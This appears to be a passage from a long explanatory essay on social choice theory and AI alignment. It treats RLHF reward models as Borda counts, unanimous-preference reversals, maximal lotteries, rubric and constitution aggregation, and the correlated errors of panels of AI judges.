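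These results raise a problem for the metavote. Kornhauser and Sager hoped that judges would choose a method on its merits, but many of Bonnefon's participants seem to have chosen based on the outcome, even though they had no stake in it. A group can limit this by choosing its procedure before it knows how its members will vote.

In *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2017) studied a related choice, in which a group judges a network of arguments that defeat one another. The group can adopt the most popular judgment on each argument, or refuse to adopt any judgment that contradicts one of its members. People generally favoured the popular judgment, though not under all conditions.

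Bonnefon's experiments don't show whether people would accept a premise-based verdict that every judge rejects, which would be a much harder test of this tolerance. In his examples, at least two of the seven judges always agreed with the result of the separate votes.

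## What does training on pooled human preferences do with disagreement?

Developers who use RLHF rarely ask raters to vote on whether reasons or conclusions should count. They usually show a rater two answers to a prompt and record only which one she prefers, so only her conclusion can count.

### From label to policy

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard process in three stages.

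1. *Labels.* The dataset stores each prompt with the answer that the rater preferred and the one she rejected.
2. *Reward model.* Developers fit the reward function, r, to the pooled labels, as if all raters shared one standard and differed only by random error.
3. *Policy.* Developers train the language model, or policy, on these rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

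The first stage discards the evaluators' reasons. If the three evaluators compare an answer to the user's request with a refusal, evaluators 2 and 3 both prefer the refusal. Their labels are identical although their reasons differ, and the later stages use only the labels. Conitzer and colleagues observe that principles "play no role at all" in this kind of training.

RLHF therefore resembles the conclusion-based procedure. This comparison applies judgment aggregation to RLHF and is not a finding from RLHF research. It is also imperfect, because a committee that votes on a conclusion decides one case, whereas a reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared. The reward model has only past verdicts to work from, and verdicts alone would have given Mongin's fourth judge little guidance too.

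The last stage can also turn a divided vote into nearly uniform behaviour. Under the usual penalty, the ideal policy is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(β · r(y))

where π₀ is the original model's probability of giving answer y, and β sets how strongly training pursues reward. If the reward model fits the evaluators' split exactly, the refusal scores log 2, or about 0.69, more than the answer. A model that started at even odds would then refuse 67 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 97 per cent of the time with β = 5.

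### Reward training as a Borda count

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a rater prefers answer y to answer z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Equal rewards give even odds, and a larger gap makes the preference more certain. Developers choose the rewards that minimize the loss

L(r) = − Σ P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))

where P(y ≻ z) is the share of raters who prefer y to z, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different answers. The loss is high when the rewards make common preferences look improbable.

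If the raters hold different values, no single true reward lies behind their choices, but minimizing the loss still produces a ranking. With complete data and a free choice of score for every answer, it is the ranking of the Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Each rater gives an answer one point for every other answer she ranks below it. The average number of points per rater is

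B(y) = Σ P(y ≻ z), summed over all z other than y.

Halpern and colleagues' proof assumes that raters compare every pair equally often and that the loss has a minimum at finite rewards.

1. At the minimum, a small change in r(y) leaves the loss unchanged. The derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) is the sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z) over all other answers z, so this sum must be zero.
2. Therefore B(y) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)). The fitted rewards give each answer the same expected number of points as the raters did.
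3. Add σ(0) = ½ to both sides, so that the sum on the right includes y itself. Then B(y) + ½ = f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z)) over all answers z.
4. The function f is the same for every answer and always increases with t. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and the reverse.

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo already had the identity in step 2 in 1929, when he was working out how to score tournaments.

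According to Halpern and colleagues, an answer gains under this rule by doing acceptably against many rivals, even if it loses a direct contest with one of them. The rule therefore favours compromises over answers that divide people, and critics of the Borda count object that it rewards blandness for the same reason.

### How a cycle becomes a ranking

Conitzer and colleagues describe 23 voters who rank three options. Here the options are answers to a prompt and the voters are raters.

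| Number of raters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

A majority of 12 to 11 prefers A to B, a majority of 13 to 10 prefers B to C, and a majority of 15 to 8 prefers C to A. These majorities form a Condorcet cycle, so no ranking agrees with all three. The Borda totals are 25 points for C, 24 for B and 20 for A. Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss produces the same order, with rewards of about 0.29 for C and 0.23 for B when A's reward is set at 0.

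| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Share implied by the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 52% | 44% |
| B over C | 57% | 49% |
| C over A | 65% | 57% |

The rewards understate every majority preference in the cycle by 8 percentage points, and in two of the three pairs they rank the majority's choice lower. The errors are equal because each answer's expected points must match its actual points. The rewards predict too few points for A against B, so they must predict too many for A against C by the same amount, and the same holds for the other two answers.

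No choice of rewards could have preserved the cycle, because if C has a higher reward than B and B has a higher reward than A, then C has a higher reward than A. A reward model therefore ranks answers consistently however much the raters disagree, so its consistency is not evidence that they share a standard.

The method gives up independence to achieve this consistency. If the developers had never included A, B would have received a higher reward than C, since 13 of the 23 raters prefer B to C. With A included, C receives the higher reward, although no rater has changed their mind about B and C. The ranking of two answers therefore depends on which other answers the developers sample, including near-duplicates.

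Giving up independence is not a mistake in itself, and Conitzer and colleagues take the general lesson of Arrow's theorem to be that it must be given up. But many rules do so, and they can rank the same options differently. For the same 23 people, a rule that drops the narrowest majority in the cycle gives the order B, C, A, while one that repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places gives A, B, C. A developer who minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss has also chosen a rule that gives up independence, perhaps without knowing it.

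#### Taking the majority first

Halpern and colleagues report that many developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the other labels as noise. Every P(y ≻ z) then becomes 0 or 1, and an answer's Borda score becomes the number of other answers it beats by majority. Ranking answers by that number is the Copeland rule, another classic voting method.

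Copeland and Borda can choose different winners. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both rivals by three votes to two, so it wins under Copeland. B wins under Borda with seven points to A's six, because nobody ranks it last. In the 23-person cycle, each answer beats one rival, so majority labels would give all three the same reward. Like the generalized Slater rule, training on majority labels ignores how large the majorities were.

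### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Borda count never reverses a preference that everyone in a group shares, because if everyone prefers y to z, everyone gives y more points. But real reward models cannot set each answer's score independently. They calculate scores from an answer's features using a limited number of parameters, which also lets them score new answers.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies linear rewards, which are weighted sums of an answer's features. It proves that for a broad class of convex losses, including Bradley–Terry, the best-fitting reward can rank an answer below one that every rater considers worse. This can happen even when the data covers every pair and each rater's own ranking fits a linear reward.

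*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a simpler construction that needs only four answers and three raters. In this version with invented numbers, two raters care only about how useful an answer is, and the third cares only about how cautious it is.

| Answer | Usefulness | Caution | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Polished | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.003 |
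| Bold | 3 | −4 | 0.55 |
| Bolder | 4 | −6 | 0.86 |

Every rater prefers the polished answer to the plain one, but the polished answer gets a lower reward. The weights that minimize the loss are about −0.07 for usefulness and −0.19 for caution, although no rater dislikes either quality. Most of the loss comes from the five comparisons that involve a bold answer, where the raters split two to one. To fit those splits, the rewards must differ by particular amounts, and two weights are just enough to produce those differences. The polished and plain answers are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

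The problem persists with more flexible rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on parameter size. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks. Majority labels do not solve the problem for linear rewards either. Ge and colleagues proved that every linear rule that depends only on which answer the majority prefers in each comparison can reverse a unanimous preference.

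Changing the data can help. The difference between two answers' features has a direction and a length, and in the table the differences that involve a bold answer are hundreds of times longer than the one between the polished and plain answers. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that if the differences cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, the best linear reward respects every unanimous preference, provided that at least two raters differ, though it can still overrule majorities. Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling, but to cover all directions evenly they may need to reweight the comparisons or collect new ones.

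These proofs show that reversals can happen, but not how often. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) counted reversals in data from a deliberation experiment, where people in groups of five each ranked four statements written by a language model. In samples of 500 groups, a linear Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.2 per cent of unanimous preferences and 22.7 per cent of the other majority preferences. A linear reward that they fitted specifically to avoid reversals reversed 0.4 and 1.7 per cent. This suggests that most of the reversals came from the Bradley–Terry loss, not from an inability of linear rewards to match the rankings.

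### Representing a population or fitting one reward

A reward model's features also determine which disagreements it can detect. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) illustrate this in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* with a symmetric cycle in which two thirds of raters prefer the first answer to the second, two thirds the second to the third, and two thirds the third to the first.

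If the features do not distinguish the first answer from the third, the reward model must give both the same reward, although two thirds of raters prefer the third. If the features distinguish all three answers, the model can score each one separately but still cannot fit the data. Matching a two-thirds majority requires a difference of log 2 between two rewards, so the three differences around the cycle would have to add up to 3 log 2. But differences around a cycle always add up to zero, because the cycle ends at the reward where it started.

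Dong and colleagues prove that these two kinds of failure account for all the avoidable loss. Let p be the share of raters who prefer one answer to another, and let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that have the same features. Then

excess loss = average of D(p ‖ p̃) + average of D(p̃ ‖ σ(r(y) − r(z)))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities. The first average is the *embedding loss*, which comes from blurring distinct answers together. The second is the *agreement cost*, which comes from forcing the remaining preferences into a single reward.

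In the symmetric cycle, merging the first and third answers makes every averaged preference 50 per cent. The agreement cost is then zero, and the embedding loss is about 0.057 per comparison of different answers. If the features distinguish all three answers, the embedding loss is zero but the agreement cost is 0.057, because richer features reveal the contradiction in the preferences but don't resolve it.

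Dong and colleagues ran experiments with synthetic data and with people's preferences among jokes, types of sushi and chatbot replies. As the features became richer, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Dong and colleagues also extend the result to direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

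The two terms do trade off, but this gives developers little reason to prefer coarse features. A reward model with richer features can give two answers the same reward, so it can reproduce any rewards a coarser model gives. If training finds the best reward, extra detail cannot raise the total loss. If the loss is lowest at an intermediate level of detail, the cause must be limits on the permitted rewards or imperfect fitting.

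### Randomizing instead of ranking

A developer can avoid breaking the cycle by using a *maximal lottery* instead of a ranking. The lottery gives each answer a probability, chosen so that no other lottery would beat it on average. Let M(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A lottery is maximal if, for every answer z, the average of M(y, z) is at least zero when each answer y is weighted by its probability in the lottery.

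The 23 raters prefer A to B by a margin of 1 vote, B to C by 3 and C to A by 7. Their maximal lottery gives each answer a probability proportional to the margin between the other two.

| Answer | Probability | Average margin if the opponent picks it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3/11 (27%) | (7 × −1 + 1 × 7)/11 = 0 |
| B | 7/11 (64%) | (3 × 1 + 1 × −3)/11 = 0 |
| C | 1/11 (9%) | (3 × −7 + 7 × 3)/11 = 0 |

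C has the highest Bradley–Terry reward but the lowest probability in the lottery. An RLHF policy also randomizes, but it gives C more often as β grows. If the original model was equally likely to give each answer, the policy would give C 37 per cent of the time with β = 1 and 76 per cent with β = 20. The lottery's probabilities come from the disagreement between evaluators. If one answer beats every rival by a majority, the lottery always selects it.

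*Nash learning from human feedback* extends this idea to the training of language models. Developers train a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as the payoffs in a game between two policies. The aim is a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

π* = arg max over π of the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that people prefer an answer from π to one from π′. For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers and no penalty for leaving the original model, the solution is a maximal lottery. With open-ended text, developers approach it by repeatedly training the policy against versions of itself.

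Halpern and colleagues also report a welfare argument for this method. Suppose each rater's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1, and her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with sharpness η. When η is high, she nearly always picks the answer she likes more. The *distortion* of a policy is the highest average satisfaction any policy could achieve divided by the average this one achieves, in the worst case consistent with the data. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved that when each rater makes one comparison and η is large, no rule can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. Maximal lotteries achieve this bound. The Borda winner's worst-case distortion is at least about η and may grow as fast as η².

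The guarantee concerns average satisfaction, a natural goal when raters differ in taste. The guarantee is a weaker defence when the question has a correct answer, because a policy that randomizes over contradictory answers will sometimes be wrong. Two users who ask the same question may also get opposite replies, with no reason given for the difference.

Randomizing also doesn't help with the three evaluators' original dilemma. They face only two options, and a majority prefers the refusal, so the maximal lottery always selects it. Nash learning preserves a cycle among verdicts on whole answers, whereas the evaluators' conflict is among their majority judgments on need, harm and what to do.

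### What comparisons leave out

If evaluator 3 is replaced with someone who agrees with evaluator 2 that the need is legitimate but the harm is too great, the labels stay the same, with two raters for refusing and one for answering. The premise-based procedure would answer with the original panel, where a majority accepted each premise, but refuse with the new one, where a majority rejects the premise about harm. Any method that uses only these labels, including Bradley–Terry, Copeland and maximal lotteries, must treat the two panels alike, so it cannot match the premise-based procedure on both.

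Complete comparison data contains cycles, the size of majorities and unanimous preferences, and developers lose these through the rule or type of reward they choose. Ge and colleagues designed a rule for linear rewards that respects unanimous preferences, and maximal lotteries respond to both cycles and the size of majorities. Raters' reasons, however, were never in the data, though comparisons on other prompts may give indirect evidence of them, for instance if the same raters stop preferring refusals once a request is harmless. Developers who pool labels without tracking who gave them cannot use this evidence, because they cannot follow a rater from one prompt to the next.

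Comparisons also omit how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues note that when raters split evenly between two answers, they may all be nearly indifferent, or each half may detest the other's choice. They report that, under certain assumptions about raters' preferences, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one is enough to distinguish these cases. This would show how strongly raters object to an answer, but not their reasons for objecting.

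A forced choice also hides cases where a rater finds both answers acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants rated answers to 107 prompts about local life. Each prompt had three answers, and three people judged each answer on its own as acceptable or not. For 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard an answer that most raters accepted. Chua and colleagues attribute this to legitimate differences in cultural and historical perspective. One of their examples is Malaysia's independence, which people may date to 1957, when Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

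The figure is weak evidence for that explanation. Participants accepted 65 per cent of answers, and if they had approved answers at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. A reward model could also give high scores to several answers, so the problem is worst when developers train on a single winner. However, participants wrote a short justification for each rating, which shows that raters can give reasons along with verdicts.

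Conitzer and colleagues propose including such reasons in the training data. Each rater would justify her ranking by stating how well every answer satisfies the principles on a fixed list. Developers would then train a model to rate answers on each principle separately and combine those ratings into an overall score. These data would distinguish evaluator 2 from evaluator 3, but the developers would have to decide which principles to list and how much each one counts.

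## What changes when evaluators judge separate criteria or principles?

Developers who score answers by a rubric, or compare them by the principles of a constitution, already collect separate judgments on each reason for a verdict. They then have to combine several judges' views on several criteria, and the overall verdict can depend on whether they combine across judges or across criteria first.

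### Pooling criteria, verdicts or sums

To apply judgment aggregation to rubrics, suppose three judges score an answer from 0 to 10 for accuracy and for safety, and the answer passes if it gets at least 6 on both.

| | Accuracy | Safety | Sum | At least 6 on both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 8 | 8 | 16 | yes |
| Judge 2 | 9 | 4 | 13 | no |
| Judge 3 | 4 | 9 | 13 | no |
| Mean | 7 | 7 | 14 | yes |
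| Median | 8 | 8 | 13 | yes |

The answer passes if the panel pools the scores on each criterion and then applies the pass rule, but it fails by two votes to one if each judge applies the rule and the panel counts their verdicts. These are the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures, with scores in place of yes-or-no judgments on the premises.

The conflict disappears if the panel uses only weighted sums and means. Let sᵢₖ be judge i's score on criterion k, wₖ the weight of that criterion and n the number of judges. Then

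(1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ wₖsᵢₖ = Σₖ wₖ · (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢₖ

On the left, each judge adds up her own weighted scores and the panel averages the sums. On the right, the panel averages the scores on each criterion and then adds up the weighted averages. Both sides add the same numbers in a different order, so they are always equal. With equal weights, both equal 14 for the scores in the table.

Medians lack this property. The median scores for accuracy and safety add up to 16, but the median of the judges' sums is 13. The equation also requires all judges to use the same weights. Suppose judge 1 cares equally about both criteria, judge 2 only about safety, and judge 3 only about accuracy. Their overall scores out of 10 are then 8, 4 and 4, which average 5.3. But the panel's average weight for each criterion is one half, and applying these weights to the average scores gives 7.

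Pass marks bring the conflict back even when judges use the same weights. If an answer needs a sum of 14 to pass, the panel's mean just passes, but only judge 1's own sum does, so most of the judges would fail the answer. The panel can avoid this by applying the pass mark only to the pooled sum, but then a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. An answer with 10 for accuracy and 4 for safety would also pass. A developer who requires a minimum safety score needs a separate cutoff for it, and then has to choose again between pooling the criterion scores and pooling the verdicts.

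The theorems also assume that every evaluator applies the shared rule correctly, which AI judges do not always do. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) reports that language models apply policies inconsistently when they decide in one step whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. It proposes VERDICT, a system in which a language model turns the trial's requirements and the patient's record into separate conditions, and a logic solver derives the decision from them. On two sets of 552 and 363 patient–trial pairs, VERDICT was more accurate than the systems it was compared with, though a panel of AI judges had supplied the labels for the larger set. The solver prevents errors of logic, but the model can still misread the record. VERDICT is a single judge, but a panel could use the same method to ensure that each member's verdict follows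 from their judgments on the criteria.

### Evidence from panels of AI judges

A judge who sees a whole rubric at once may let her impression of one criterion influence her view of the others, which psychologists call a halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judging one criterion at a time with judging the whole rubric in a single request. Three fast, low-priced language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) each judged 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion both ways, always giving a separate verdict on each criterion. The texts came from nine sets with human labels, including chemistry answers, health advice, dialogues and essays by learners of English.

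Whether the models judged criteria together or separately made little difference to accuracy, the share of verdicts that matched the human labels. Of the 27 changes in accuracy, one for each model on each set of texts, only two remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In both cases, the models, Luna and Gemini, improved by about 6 percentage points on the essays when given the whole rubric. Luna's accuracy rose from 13 to 31 per cent on syntax but fell from 45 to 33 per cent on cohesion.

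Individual verdicts changed more than accuracy did when models judged criteria separately rather than as a whole rubric. Between 12 and 24 per cent of a model's verdicts differed between the two arrangements, compared with 7 to 14 per cent when Rao and Callison-Burch repeated whole-rubric requests. The two arrangements ran eight days apart, so model updates may explain part of the difference. Judging whole rubrics cost 19 to 45 per cent less.

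Rao and Callison-Burch then took the median of the three models' verdicts on each criterion. The median was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge, and on the essays it was 12.8 points less accurate with separate criteria and 14.7 points less accurate with whole rubrics. When judging separate criteria on the essays, Gemini matched the human label 30 per cent of the time, and the other two models matched it 14 and 15 per cent of the time. When those two models agree, the median is the verdict they share, even if Gemini's differs.

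The essays are an extreme case, since on the other eight sets the median of the whole-rubric verdicts trailed the best judge by at most 2.5 points. The essay labels are also unusually sensitive to rounding. Nearly half of them were averages halfway between two levels, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded these up. They also identified the best judge after seeing the results, which a developer choosing a judge in advance cannot do. The experiment tests only the first half of the premise-based procedure, because the panel never derived an overall verdict from its pooled judgments on the criteria.

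The choice between the median and the mean can matter too. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) had 26 language models act as lawyers in 461 cases based on real court opinions. Each model questioned a simulated client and wrote a legal memo. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged whether the model had asked the questions and covered the issues that legal experts had listed. Each judge's score for a list is the share of items it marks as met, and the panel's score is the median of the three judges' scores.

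Zhang and colleagues calculated how 168,383 of these panel scores would change if the panel used the mean instead of the median. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change ranged from 0.035 to 0.066, depending on what the judges were scoring. Changes were largest for the experts' lists of questions and issues, where about half of the scores changed by more than 0.05. If two judges give 1 and the third gives 0, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.67, a score that no judge gave. The comparison does not show which rule comes closer to an expert's assessment.

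Zhang and colleagues defend the median as the equivalent of a majority vote. The two are equivalent for a single yes-or-no item but can differ for a list. If three judges assess a list of three items and each rejects a different one, every judge's score is two thirds, so the median is also two thirds. But a majority accepts each item, so voting item by item would give full marks. The three employees who disagreed about the safety device voted in the same pattern.

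The panel's rule for combining scores also depends on which model it is judging. Judges don't score models from their own company, so the panel averages the two remaining scores for those models. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore get the mean of two scores, while all others get the median of three. In legal reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 ranks fifth with 0.440 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview sixth with 0.435. Changing the rule typically shifts a single score by much more than that 0.005 gap, though these shifts may partly cancel out over many cases.

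### Principles chosen by the public

In constitutional AI, developers word each principle as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". An AI judge compares two answers by one of these principles, and the developers train the model on the judge's choices. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this method more transparent than RLHF, which relies on the opaque choices of paid raters, because the public can read and debate the principles. The paper leaves open who should write the principles.

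*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public input into AI, asked 1,002 US adults how a chatbot should behave. The participants matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but all had some familiarity with generative AI. On Polis, an online platform for collecting opinions, they voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements and could add their own. The organisers removed duplicates and unusable entries, leaving 275 statements.

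Huang and colleagues did not simply select the statements with the most votes. They used participants' voting patterns to sort them into two opinion groups, A and B, and gave each statement s a *group-aware consensus* score:

GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

where each factor is the estimated probability that a member of that group agrees with the statement. Suppose group A contains two thirds of the participants. If all of group A and 60 per cent of group B agree with a statement, it has 87 per cent support overall but a score of only 0.60. If 87 per cent of each group agree, overall support is the same but the score is 0.76. The formula therefore favours statements that both groups support, and it limits how far a large group can outvote a small one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* nevertheless points out that the result is still a kind of majority rule.

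The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723. In judgment aggregation terms, this rule violates independence, because whether a statement is selected depends on how well the other statements score and on how votes on those statements divide the participants into groups.

The high cutoff gives some protection against contradictions. For the product to reach 0.723, the two groups' agreement rates must average at least 85 per cent, so the shares that withhold agreement average at most 15 per cent. If every participant had voted on every statement and held consistent views, everyone would have to withhold agreement from at least one statement in a contradictory set. Six times 15 per cent is less than 100, so, as with supermajority rules, no set of up to six selected statements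 could be contradictory, though a set of seven could. The guarantee for six is only approximate here, because participants typically voted on a few dozen of the 275 statements.

#### What the trained model showed

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions: one used a public constitution and the other used Anthropic's. About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public one put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities.

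The two models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3 per cent for the public model and 72.4 for the other) and school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Its answers to opinion questions were slightly further from those of every US political group than the other model's were, probably because it declined to answer more often. But when someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

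Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. Their harmlessness ratings showed a barely significant gap, but Huang and colleagues describe it inconsistently, so it is unclear which model did better.

These results suggest that public input can change a model without making it less capable. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the model follows the public's principles, so the results do not establish that it does. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write and test constitutions, notes that researchers had yet to investigate how far a model trained this way follows any specific principle. It cites the Collective Constitutional AI project as one example of the approach.

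#### Later projects

Other projects have since extended public input. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) set out to combine the public's wishes with expert knowledge. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes three more. The Collective Intelligence Project has tested "alignment assemblies", in which people deliberate about AI. The Democracy Levels Framework distinguishes degrees of participation, from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. A framework by the organisation Metagov identifies points in AI development where the public could take part.

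Bachmann and colleagues argue that a constitution comes too late for many important decisions. People may also have views on whether to build a system at all, which data to use, how to settle conflicting labels and what goals to train for. The researchers propose treating each decision as a social choice problem, but they do not test any procedure with real participants.

### When accepted principles conflict

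Huang and colleagues selected each principle separately and left any trade-offs to the model. Their public constitution includes principles favouring the response that is "as helpful to the user as possible" and the one that "least invades privacy". Both have broad support, but they conflict if a user asks for the home address of a friend who has stopped replying to messages. The first principle favours giving the address, and the second favours refusing.

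The implications of the votes depend on how people understood the principles. If they took the principles as rules without exceptions, anyone who agreed with both has contradicted herself about this case. The theorems then do not apply, because they assume that each individual is consistent. If people took the principles to mean that helpfulness and privacy each count for something, there is no contradiction, but their votes do not settle which counts for more.

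The training method still determines how much each value counts. In the standard version of constitutional AI, the system draws a principle at random for each comparison. Suppose ten principles bear on the friend's address, seven favour refusing, and the AI judge always follows the principle it draws. About 70 per cent of the labels will then favour refusing, and the Bradley–Terry reward for refusing will be higher by log(7/3), or about 0.85. In effect, the developers are pooling weighted sums, and a value's weight is the number of principles that express it.

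Huang and colleagues merged similar statements so that repetition would not give an idea extra weight. But merging also affects the weights. They turned six statements about avoiding harm into three principles, and three statements about racism and sexism into one. They acknowledge that they weighted all the principles equally even though people probably care more about some than others.

Participants could vote on priorities instead, for example on whether privacy matters more than helpfulness. But with three or more principles, the majorities could form a Condorcet cycle. Participants could also judge particular cases, which Huang and colleagues suggest as a way to make vague principles more precise. The developers would then have majority votes on both reasons and conclusions, and these could contradict each other as the three evaluators' votes do.

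### Aggregating whole value systems

A more ambitious proposal is to combine people's values, what they mean by them and how they rank them. In *Finding our common moral values*, Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) represent a value v by two functions:

v⁺(a, c) and v⁻(a, c), each between −1 and 1

Each value assigns two scores to an action in a given context. The first measures how good it is, according to that value, to perform the action, and the second how good it is not to perform it. The two scores cannot both be positive or both be negative. At the scene of a road accident, for example, benevolence gives helping a positive score and not helping a negative one. A *value system* is a set of values ranked by importance, and an aggregation function turns the value systems of n people into one for the group.

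If everyone interprets the values the same way, the group only needs to combine their rankings, which it can do with ordinary voting rules. If interpretations differ, it must combine those too, and agreement on the ranking can be misleading. Abia and colleagues imagine two people who both rank security first. One thinks security requires widespread gun ownership, and the other thinks it requires strict gun control. The group will also rank security first, but its combined interpretation may match neither person's. For instance, if they score wider gun ownership at +1 and −1, the average is 0, so the group can't use its top-ranked value to decide on gun ownership.

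This is close to what Mongin calls spurious unanimity, and the same problem may affect public constitutions. Huang and colleagues found little polarization in the votes they collected and took this as a sign of common ground. But one of the selected principles favours the response "most oriented towards the good", which people with opposing ideas of the good could all support. Huang and colleagues note that people may agree on a general principle but disagree about how to apply it.

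Abia and colleagues recommend combining personal interpretations only when they differ slightly. They also suggest choosing the collective value system whose decisions would differ least from those of the individual systems. They knew of only one existing method for aggregating value systems, by Lera-Leri and colleagues, and nobody had studied its formal properties.

Their main application is participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. About 138,000 people took part in Paris in 2023, or 6.5 per cent of the population. A value system that represented the whole city could help correct for who turns out to vote. Comparing decisions would tie the group's values to the projects it funds, but it would treat two residents as agreeing whenever they would fund the same projects, even if their reasons conflict.

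## Does adding more AI judges make a verdict more reliable?

AI judges are cheap to add, so a developer who distrusts one can ask nine and count their votes. The jury theorem supports trusting the majority only if each judge is right more often than not and the judges' errors are independent. Researchers have tested both assumptions on AI judges that vote without seeing one another's answers.

### Effective panel size

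Suppose n judges are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ. At ρ = 0 the errors are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 the judges always err together. If σ² is the variance of one judge's errors, the variance of the panel's average error is

(σ²/n) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For m independent judges it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the panel's *effective size*, the number of independent judges whose average would be equally steady:

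m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.4, m is 9/4.2, or about 2.1. With 99 judges it is still below 2.5, because m cannot exceed 1/ρ.

A panel's effective size does not determine how often its majority is right. In two invented panels, each judge is right 70 per cent of the time and the correlation between judges' votes is 0.4. In the first, all the judges copy a single vote on a random 40 per cent of questions and vote independently on the rest. The majority of a very large panel is then right 88 per cent of the time. In the second, half the questions are easy and each judge gets 99 per cent of them right, while the other half are misleading and each judge gets only 41 per cent right. The majority of a very large panel then gets nearly every easy question right and nearly every misleading one wrong, so it is right 50 per cent of the time, well below a single judge's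 70 per cent.

### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the effective size of a panel of nine models from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The models judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets, and 100 people had labelled each item. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, a judge picks the better of two explanations. The label most people chose counted as correct. In a fourth dataset, RewardBench, a judge picks the better of two AI answers.

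Real judges are not equally correlated, so Kohli put the average correlation over all 36 pairs of judges into the formula. On MNLI the correlations ran from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.391, which gives an effective size of 2.18. A second method, which does not assume equal correlations, divides the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix and gives 2.16.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
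|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective size | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the panel beat its best member, Qwen3-32B, by two items in a thousand, but on the other datasets the best member did better. The panel is still useful because a developer without labelled data cannot tell which judge is best, and the average judge on MNLI was right only 67.5 per cent of the time.

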